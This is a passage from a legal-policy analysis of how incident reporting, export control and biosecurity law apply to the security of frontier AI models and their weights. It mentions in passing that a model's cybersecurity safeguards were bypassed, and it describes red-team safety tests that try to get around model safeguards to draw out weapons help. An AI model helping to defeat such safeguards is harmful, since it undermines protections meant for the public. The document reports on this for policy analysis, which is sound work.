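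In the April case, an early report could help in several ways. The same intruder may be inside other developers' networks, and a government could warn those developers without naming the first victim. Intelligence agencies might be able to find out who has the copy. If the model has dangerous biological abilities, health authorities would know that its safeguards no longer limit who can use it. These are the main ways left to limit the damage once the weights have been copied, though none of them gets the weights back. A company left to decide for itself has good reasons to keep quiet, because news of the theft could drive away customers and investors.

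The first objection is that a broad duty would produce too many reports. The FRONTIER Act covers "unauthorized access" to weights even if nobody copied them or meant harm, so a researcher who opened a checkpoint with an expired permission could trigger a federal report within three days. Companies that fear a daily fine will report anything doubtful, and officials might then miss a serious theft. The danger is real but probably smaller than in general cybersecurity, because only a small number of companies train frontier models, whereas CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover more than 316,000 organisations. A sensible rule could require an immediate report when someone has probably copied or altered weights, and a periodic summary of lesser access violations.

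The worry about leaks is harder to answer, because a report that explains how an intruder reached the weights would help the next intruder, and government networks are targets too. The three states require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That limits what a leak could reveal, but also what officials can do, because a short description needn't say which weakness the thief used. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. In Illinois, each report goes to two offices, which may pass it on, and under the FRONTIER Act dozens of state attorneys general could opt in.

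The government may still be able to use a confidential report against the company that sent it. Under the EU Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and CIRCIA goes further by restricting the use of reports in enforcement. The state laws have no similar protection. A developer that reports a theft may be giving the attorney general evidence that it broke its own security framework, so it has a reason to conclude that the incident didn't have to be reported. A legislature could follow CIRCIA, which protects the report itself but leaves officials free to prove negligence from other evidence.

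Under a better design, developers would therefore send the technical details to one agency that can handle them securely and has the expertise to use them, and other authorities would receive only what they need to act. That agency would also need permission to warn other developers quickly, because an intruder who has succeeded once may already be trying the same method elsewhere.

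## Do export controls reach model weights and access to models?

An intruder can send a model's weights to another country long before the first incident report is due. Export control law aims to stop sensitive technology from going abroad, and its penalties in the United States are far heavier than the fines in the state AI laws. But it regulates where an item goes and who receives it, and mostly leaves the owner to decide how to guard it. Any security duty for developers would therefore arise indirectly, from the need to know exactly who can access the weights.

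### How US export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, whether it is in a drawing, a file or a spoken explanation.

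Almost everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, but most exports don't need a licence. An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item a classification number and shows which destinations require a licence. It then checks the recipient and the intended use, because supplying a foreign military intelligence service, for example, can require a licence even if the item isn't on the list. The exporter makes these assessments itself and risks a penalty for mistakes.

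BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for particular transactions by sending it an *is-informed letter*. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US, the EAR treats this as a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, green card holders and recognised refugees are not foreign persons. The rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

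The EAR don't apply to published technology and software, so they don't cover a research paper on a training method or the weights of a model that anyone can download. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary science, because licensing what everyone can already read achieves little. But it has an odd effect for hazardous models, since a developer might need a licence to show unpublished weights to one Canadian colleague, but not to send that colleague a copy after publishing them.

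Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties don't require intent and can reach twice the value of the transaction, which for a frontier model could be far more than California's maximum of $1 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting.

### Model weights on the control list

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an entry, 4E091, for certain model weights, as Cleary Trade Watch records. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The EU's Code of Practice later made similar exclusions.

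The rule also applied to weights trained abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the rule extended US jurisdiction over the newly controlled weights worldwide. The legal basis was that the advanced chips used for training contain or depend on US technology. Data centres that wanted to obtain those chips more easily had to accept conditions on access and security. These conditions were the closest US export law had come to a security duty for training sites, though a company could avoid them by using an ordinary licence or different chips.

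Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports the Commerce Department's argument that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". The formal repeal came only in November 2026, so for 18 months the control list had an entry for model weights that nobody enforced. Some accounts date the rescission to the May 2025 announcement instead.

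### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public after blocking it from cybersecurity tasks. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials how to bypass those safeguards.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it covered foreign employees at Anthropic's offices. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that a later lawsuit claimed the company had about 90 minutes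 to comply.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States. The company called the export order disproportionate and said that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that eased the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in an analysis on Mondaq (2026) that the second letter did not exempt Fable 5. The government reportedly withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after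 imposing it.

### Is a prompt an export?

The June letter rested on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by telling a company that it needs a licence. However, the Act describes an interagency process for identifying those technologies, with a period for public comment. The government would have to explain how two models released by one company fitted into that process.

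The other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreign person. That would include people with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract with Fable 5. Officials could answer that a spy can easily pose as such a lawyer, but that risk better justifies checking customers than excluding all of them.

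A more basic objection is that using a model remotely may not be an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could argue that access to a model is a release because distillation lets a rival copy some of the model's abilities from its answers. But the essay points to a 2016 rule under which theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release. It also compares distillation with reverse engineering, which can recover something like source code from object code. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though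 it can be reverse engineered. Distillation is weak evidence that the rules already cover every prompt, though it may be a good reason to change them.

Rozenshtein describes a narrower theory that avoids this problem. If a model's answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain software for cyberattacks, the answer itself could be controlled technology, and sending it to someone abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. This theory could support a duty to filter dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that the filters didn't work, which Anthropic disputed.

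The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. BIS had lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it claimed. Courts usually treat bills that have not become law with caution, since legislators sometimes act just to remove doubt, but BIS's support for this one strengthens the critics' argument. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if a new Congress revived it, BIS would need to establish that a model was a controlled item.

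These objections are much weaker against a control on the weights. An employee who opens a file of weights has the working model, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat weights as the natural subject of export control. In the June letter, the government tried to regulate access to the model as a whole, which required a difficult legal argument that a rule about who may hold a copy would not have needed.

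### The unanswered lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion is a US company that makes software for litigators, and it employs developers who are Canadian nationals and work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm from losing Fable 5 was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and raised free-speech objections, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the directive and indicated that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports.

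No ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026. The government's retreat makes one less likely, because federal courts don't normally decide disputes that no longer have practical consequences. Legion could rely on an exception for government actions that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a court to review. Even then, it would probably have to show that the department acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies.

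Without a ruling, the government can still use the June letter as a template for the next one. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that individual enforcement actions can add up to a system of rules that nobody has openly debated. He also notes that the letter left unclear whether the government would control any model with a dangerous ability, or only a model that gives an adversary something other available models don't. The first test is easier to apply to a model still in training, because the developer can measure an ability without surveying every rival product, but it would also cover far more models.

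### A foreign engineer on the training team

No entry on the control list now names model weights, so most foreign employees of US developers can probably work on them without a licence. The restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply. BIS could restore a weights control quickly with another letter or through a temporary category on the list for newly identified items, as Mayer Brown suggests.

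Suppose BIS adds an entry for the weights of every closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, expressly includes checkpoints, and requires a licence for all foreign persons. An engineer with Indian citizenship and Canadian permanent residency joins a training team in San Francisco on a temporary work visa. She became a permanent resident of Canada before she moved, so under the deemed export rule, showing her a checkpoint counts as an export to Canada, her most recent country of permanent residency. If she later gets a US green card, she stops being a foreign person, and showing her the checkpoint no longer requires a licence.

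Until then, what she may do without a licence depends on whether the control covers only the weights or, like the June letter, any use of the model.

| Her task | Control on weights | Control on any access |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or copying a checkpoint | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Starting a training run through software that hides the weights | Probably no licence | Licence probably needed |
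| Asking the unfinished model questions | No licence | Licence needed |
| Reading the training code or discussing methods with colleagues | Only if the control also names code or methods | Only if the control also names code or methods |

Her employer would have to check her status before giving her access. US employers already make a similar check when they petition for a skilled worker's H-1B visa, because they must state whether the job requires an export licence. Hiring only citizens would be legally risky, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship status. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle government claims about how it checked new employees for export control purposes.

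While the licence application is pending, the company has to keep her away from the weights. A written instruction might not be enough, since one mistaken file permission could lead to a violation. The company would need a separate storage system, access rights tied to each person's licence status, and logs of who opened which files. The same checks would apply to contractors, the cloud provider's support staff, and colleagues who log in from abroad. Even an American engineer who downloads a checkpoint in Toronto has exported it to Canada in the ordinary sense.

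Much of this resembles RAND's SL3, so a company that already meets that level could adapt its systems fairly easily. An export control on weights might be the first law to make a less secure company find every copy of its weights and list everyone who could open one.

Nationality is a poor guide to who might steal the weights. The rule excludes loyal foreign researchers but does nothing about a disloyal US citizen until that person sends the weights abroad or gives them to a foreigner. An intruder who steals the weights breaks the export rules, but the developer probably hasn't exported anything, so it may escape a penalty even if its defences were terrible. The rule also doesn't stop anyone from corrupting the training data.

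Export controls on weights could seriously hinder research. Rozenshtein warns that they could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that prompted them, and would make it very difficult for US developers to recruit abroad. Wide exemptions would reduce this harm, and the letter of 26 June included one for all of Anthropic's foreign employees. But a blanket exemption also removes the reason to check who those employees are. A more selective control could exempt citizens of allied countries, require licences only for a small number of others, and impose security conditions on everyone.

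The June letter, which named "the Mythos or Fable models", also shows how easily a control can miss models still in development. It might not have covered a successor in training under a different name, even if that successor was already more capable. A control meant for training would have to define models by size or ability and specify whether it covers unfinished ones.

The EU's regulation on dual-use exports has no equivalent of the US deemed export rule, and generally applies when technology leaves the EU's customs territory. A developer in Paris could normally let the same foreign engineer work on controlled weights in its office, but would have to consider whether it needed a licence before she opened them in Toronto.

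### Training sites abroad and rented chips

A developer that sends a checkpoint to its own data centre in another country is exporting it, so a control on weights would also affect where developers train models. Under the EAR, a transfer isn't an export if strong encryption protects the data from end to end and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including China and Russia. This is a useful incentive to encrypt backups, but it wouldn't help much with training, because the chips have to work on decrypted weights.

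A control on exports from the United States might also not cover weights that a developer first creates abroad. The Diffusion Rule covered them by claiming jurisdiction over weights trained on advanced chips, wherever the training took place. BIS removed both that provision and the entry for weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule that removed them restricts who can rent computing power instead. The United States had limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies appeared free to rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its interim rule on 15 November 2026, posted it for public inspection the next day, and put it into effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*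 (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

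12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 of these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, though they could use the chips to adapt or run one. WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

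Data centres can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. The rule also covers a company that rents chips and then trains a model for a Chinese client. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing power to such companies, the change of use needs permission, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

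National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need evidence of how a data centre they supply checks who owns the companies that rent from it, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks could eventually help with the problem of cloud providers not knowing that they are hosting a frontier model. But the rule concerns the customer's identity, so a US developer training in Norway would pass even if it did nothing to protect its weights.

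Some of the objections to the June letter also apply to the November rule's legal basis. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity isn't subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the user any commodity, software or technology. The rule's basis is stronger where it requires a licence to ship the chips, since a chip is clearly an item and the government has long controlled exports by their intended use. It is weaker where the rule regulates a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully and has changed only its customers.

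BIS also claims that some of this rental was already illegal. Since October 2023, its rules have restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now interprets this to cover cases where a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim because BIS had never clearly applied the phrase to rented computing power. Congress could settle the question for the most advanced chips. In November, lawmakers were trying to attach a revised AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The Act would permanently ban both the sale of these chips to China and remote access to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

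Chip licences offer the most practical way to turn export control into a security duty, because BIS can attach conditions to them. In January 2026, for example, BIS set terms for selling certain chips to China, one of which requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). BIS could add conditions about protecting weights to a licence for a large overseas training site, and refuse further chips to an operator that broke them. It has much less leverage over sites inside the United States, which don't need an export licence to buy chips.

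### When the weights are already public

Once a developer publishes its weights, the exclusion for published material applies and no one can control the spread of copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Computing power is an obvious thing to control, because anyone who wants to use the model still needs chips. A company needs thousands of chips to offer a large model to the public or to train it much further, and controls on chip sales and rental can make both harder. These controls are much less useful against a small group that wants to run a single copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them can hold a 1.05-terabyte model, and two standard eight-chip servers can hold it with some room to spare. Those two servers amount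 to about a fiftieth of the threshold in the November rule.

The government has more options before a developer publishes its weights. An is-informed letter might still apply at that stage, although a ban on publication would face a serious free-speech challenge. Officials would also need to learn of the planned release in time, and the export rules don't require the developer to announce it.

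## Does biological weapons and pathogen law reach model training?

A small group that used a published model to build a biological weapon would break laws on weapons and pathogens, which carry penalties of up to life in prison. Those laws apply to dangerous organisms, the laboratories that handle them, public research funding and people who intend harm. A developer that trains a general model on published text usually has no pathogens, laboratory, biology grant or intent to harm, so these laws usually don't apply to it.

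### Duties that bind only governments

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification, such as medical research. As Bullock and colleagues note, it also requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to stop biological weapons from proliferating within its territory. If AI models became a practical route to such a weapon, a government could conclude that it had to regulate their developers. But the Convention leaves that judgement to the government, has no inspectorate to check it, and doesn't bind companies directly.

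UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is aimed at terrorists and other groups outside government control. It requires every state to ban these groups from making or acquiring biological weapons, ban others from helping or financing them, and secure "related materials". That term includes technology on a state's own control list if someone could use it to design or produce such a weapon. No entry on the US list currently names model weights, but if the United States listed the weights of biologically dangerous models, it would arguably have an international duty to make sure developers secured them. A Security Council committee, whose mandate runs until 2032, reviews how states carry out the resolution, but it has no power over developers.

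### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The United States implements the Convention through a criminal law, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. A biological agent is a microorganism, infectious material or a component of either, and a delivery system is equipment for spreading one. Model weights are neither, but training a model could still be part of an attempt or a conspiracy if the developer planned to make a weapon with it.

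A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years in prison, covers anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, even if they have no plan to use it as a weapon. A legislature could copy this test for AI models, but it would rarely cover a general-purpose model, because one that also writes software and summarises medical papers has an obvious peaceful purpose.

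The main offence also covers anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to obtain a biological weapon. Bullock and colleagues consider whether releasing a model useful for weapons work could count as such assistance. If so, the government could sue for an injunction against the release, and repeated lawsuits might in practice become a licensing system. They find no precedent for such a suit and think the government is unlikely to use the law this way. Past cases have mostly involved people who had or wanted the materials, such as a man who tried to buy the poison ricin from an undercover FBI agent.

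Knowledge is the hardest element to prove. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a civil claim that Twitter had knowingly helped the Islamic State carry out an attack. The court held that it wasn't enough that the group had used the platform and Twitter had allegedly done too little to remove it. A developer that knows in general terms that somebody might misuse its model is in a similar position.

Another federal law makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about how to make a weapon of mass destruction, either intending that it be used for a violent federal crime or knowing that the recipient intends to use it for one. A company might violate this law if its staff concluded that a particular customer was preparing an attack and kept answering that customer's questions. During training, the company has no customers whose intentions it could know.

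Weak security doesn't meet these tests either, because a developer that protects its weights poorly hasn't knowingly helped whoever steals them, even if the thief later makes a weapon.

### Rules for listed pathogens

After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, Congress passed a law restricting access to *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous. Laboratories that hold them must register, clear their staff with the FBI and accept inspections. It is a crime to possess a select agent without registering, or to transfer one to someone whom the sender has "reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered, a standard that is easier to prove than actual knowledge.

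These rules cover the physical agent and, for some viruses, genetic material that can produce it. They don't cover descriptions of the agent, so a model can contain extensive information about every listed organism without anyone having to register. Registered laboratories do have a limited cybersecurity duty to protect the computer systems that control access to their secure areas. A developer with such a laboratory would have to secure those systems, but not a training cluster elsewhere.

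The statute could be read more broadly. It requires the Department of Health and Human Services to establish "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to select agents for terrorism or other crimes. Bullock and colleagues explain that the department could in theory use this provision to supervise models that make such agents easier to produce, and that it might be capable of supervising specialised models for drug discovery or gene editing. But the department interprets its powers much more narrowly. A court would probably also find that Congress hadn't authorised a licensing system for AI in a law about pathogens.

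### Research policy since May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for certain research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The permanent rules followed on 20 July 2026 in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. They replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research and ban federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research falls under the ban if it could, for example, make a biological agent spread more easily or make a vaccine against it less effective, and if the consequences for society could be serious.

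The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country "of concern". Researchers may otherwise build models and use them to design novel agents. The restrictions start when a funding proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. This boundary makes sense for preventing laboratory accidents, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone. It is much less useful against deliberate misuse, because an attacker might need a model's help with the design itself.

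The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding for research that uses AI. The group could recommend rules later, but its creation doesn't give developers any new duties.

A company that accepts federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including privately funded work. Each year it must report any privately funded research that meets or might meet them. If it violates the policy, it can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for more, and if it makes false certifications, it can be held liable for defrauding the government. A company without such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, but if it conducts risky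 laboratory research without proper oversight, it may find it harder to win federal contracts later.

Under the policy, funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up review bodies. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system exists.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

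Someone who designs a pathogen with a model's help still has to make it. Specialist companies manufacture DNA to order, and many voluntarily check whether a requested sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks, called *synthesis screening*, could limit the damage from a stolen model without regulating the model itself.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. Under it, recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers,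 report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded buyers can still use suppliers that don't screen. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), an entry in a bill tracker, shows that the House bill was introduced on 31 August and then went to committee. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term.

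The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening a legal duty for suppliers across the EU market, whoever pays for the research. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to it first. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their American customers, which could spread the practice faster than diplomacy would.

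The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of nucleic acid orders, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is useful, but it places little burden on them because the duty would fall on another industry. Screening may also become less reliable as models improve. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most screening systems compare orders with known pathogens and toxins, and may miss a sequence that AI has redesigned to look different but work the same way. A screening law therefore reduces but doesn't remove the need for security duties on developers.

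### When a developer does come within these laws

Some developers do more than train models on text, and a particular activity can bring part of the company under one of these laws.

| What the developer does | Law that may apply | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a select agent in its own laboratory | Select agent rules | Registration, staff clearance and inspections |
| Takes federal money for life sciences research | Federal research policy | Review of all its life sciences research |
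| Uses that money to buy synthetic DNA | Federal screening policy | Purchases only from certified suppliers |
| Knowingly helps a group that is preparing a biological attack | Criminal law | Possible life sentence |
| Shows unpublished weapons-related test results to a foreign colleague | Export control law | Possible need for a licence |

None of the first four cases creates a duty to protect model weights. A developer could also shift some of these duties to a separate company set up to run its laboratory or its grant-funded research. That would be harder in the last case, because a developer that takes biological risk seriously has to test its models for it.

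### When a safety test produces controlled information

To find out whether a model could help with a biological weapon, a developer has to try to get that help from it. Testers write difficult questions, ask the model to plan laboratory work and try to bypass its safeguards. If the model performs well, the transcripts may contain information that export law controls. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in the Lawfare article *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that sharing such material with a foreign colleague could therefore require a licence, even if both work in the same US office.

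The Commerce Department's EAR cover unpublished information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including information about biological agents designed or modified for military use. Both exclude public information, but a developer's confidential test results normally aren't public. A model trained only on public texts may also combine them into information that no single text contains.

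The foreign colleague's nationality can matter as much as the information. The engineer in the export control example is an Indian citizen with Canadian permanent residency who works in San Francisco. Under the EAR, showing her a test result counts as an export to Canada. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports, so showing her the result often wouldn't require a licence. Showing it to a Brazilian colleague probably would, because Brazil isn't a member. If the result falls under the ITAR, sharing it with either of them requires authorisation. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents.

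A first authorisation can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing in a few weeks. They can delay the release, use only American testers or risk a violation. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that some will test less thoroughly, because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to run such tests.

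It is hard to tell how much testing the rules have prevented. The article gives no example of a test that a developer cancelled or weakened because of them, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter rules. Developers can also apply early for authorisations that last several years and cover named colleagues. But that only works if they know in advance whom they will need, and a company might want to call in another expert after a surprising result.

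Another export rule bars US persons anywhere in the world from activities they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, which could worry American testers. Bloomfield and colleagues think that honest safety testing shouldn't count, and they are probably right, since the testing is meant to prevent such weapons. But a researcher who has gotten a model to produce dangerous instructions would want written confirmation of this from the Commerce Department.

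The article proposes two remedies. The agencies should first issue guidance that confirms the value of genuine safety tests, explains which licences to use, guarantees quick decisions and clarifies that the rule on US persons doesn't prevent these tests. They should then create a *safe harbour*, an exception that would let approved organisations test with foreign specialists without getting a licence each time. To prevent abuse, the agencies could limit the exception to people from low-risk countries, require staff screening and full records, and audit the organisations that use it.

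### When the model's answer is the export

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* discusses models already on the market and, like Rozenshtein, treats their answers as something export law can control. It argues that if a user in China gets controlled information from an American model, the exporter is probably the company that runs the model and gave the user access.

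The Lawfare article reports a test of this idea by the Law Reform Institute, a non-profit where two of the article's three authors work. The institute put ordinary questions to models from four leading US developers. Each model gave answers that probably contained ITAR-controlled information in at least one category of military technology. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they haven't disclosed the categories. The result supports the general concern but doesn't show that these models gave controlled information about biological weapons.

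Developers could reply that an answer is public if anyone can get it by asking the same question. The Just Security article argues that it isn't, because the model writes each answer for one person and doesn't publish it. This reading fits the wording of the rules better, but it would give developers a duty they can't reliably perform. Whether an answer needs a licence may depend on an expert's analysis of its content and on the user's nationality, which users can lie about. Civil penalties don't require fault, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model. The article therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest, taking into account what foreign models can already do.

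The argument most clearly affects security before release. Many of the employees who use internal versions with fewer safeguards are foreign nationals, so a dangerous answer on an employee's screen could be a deemed export. Just Security recommends that developers adopt *technology control plans*, which universities and defence companies already use for sensitive work. Under such a plan, developers would log how employees use internal models, screen staff, restrict physical and digital access, and carry out regular audits. The plan would mainly limit who sees controlled information, so any gain in the model's own security would be a side effect, as with an export control on weights.

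### Extending these laws to models

The safe harbour is the most practical extension because it would remove an obstacle to useful work and the agencies could create it without a new statute. They could also attach security duties to it, such as requiring approved developers to keep dangerous test results on isolated systems and to protect the tested model to a stated level. Developers would have reason to accept these conditions because they would get faster tests in return.

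The main objection is that a developer could label ordinary product development as safety testing and share controlled information more widely. Even honest use would give more people access to hazardous material, and one of them might leak it. Audits and narrow eligibility would reduce both risks. OpenAI's request for general permission is harder to defend without similar limits.

A second option is to bring models under the research policy. Before a developer trained a model on specialised biological material, a review body would weigh the risks and could require changes. Part of this process already exists under the policy, since an independent federal panel reviews proposals for research that might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function, normally within 90 days. That panel is supposed to include experts in cybersecurity as well as biology.

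This would suit a university building a model to redesign viruses better than a company building a general assistant, because the company's training run involves no particular organism for reviewers to assess. The funding condition would also miss any frontier developer that doesn't seek a biology grant. The White House acknowledges in the policy that it needs new legislation to stop all dangerous research, including privately funded work. Scientists already criticize the existing restrictions. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Extending the restrictions to computer models could also slow vaccine research, particularly if reviewers treated every biological model as a possible weapon.

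The most severe option would be a crime of recklessness. In criminal law, people are reckless if they consciously take a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon. Its head of security warns that the weights are easy to steal, but the executives refuse to pay for better protection, and a terrorist group steals the model and uses it. Under the current weapons offence, the executives have probably committed no crime, because they didn't knowingly assist the group. A recklessness standard could make them criminally liable, and the prospect of prison might change their decision even though the state laws' fines would not.

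Recklessness depends on awareness of the risk, so a developer that never ran the test would have a better defence than one that did. Civil liability under export law avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the company knew. A criminal law could avoid it by requiring developers to test first and punishing those who ignore serious results. But experts still disagree about how much practical help models give, and after a disaster a jury would have to decide whether the risk had looked substantial beforehand. Executives facing prison might also pressure staff not to write down their concerns.

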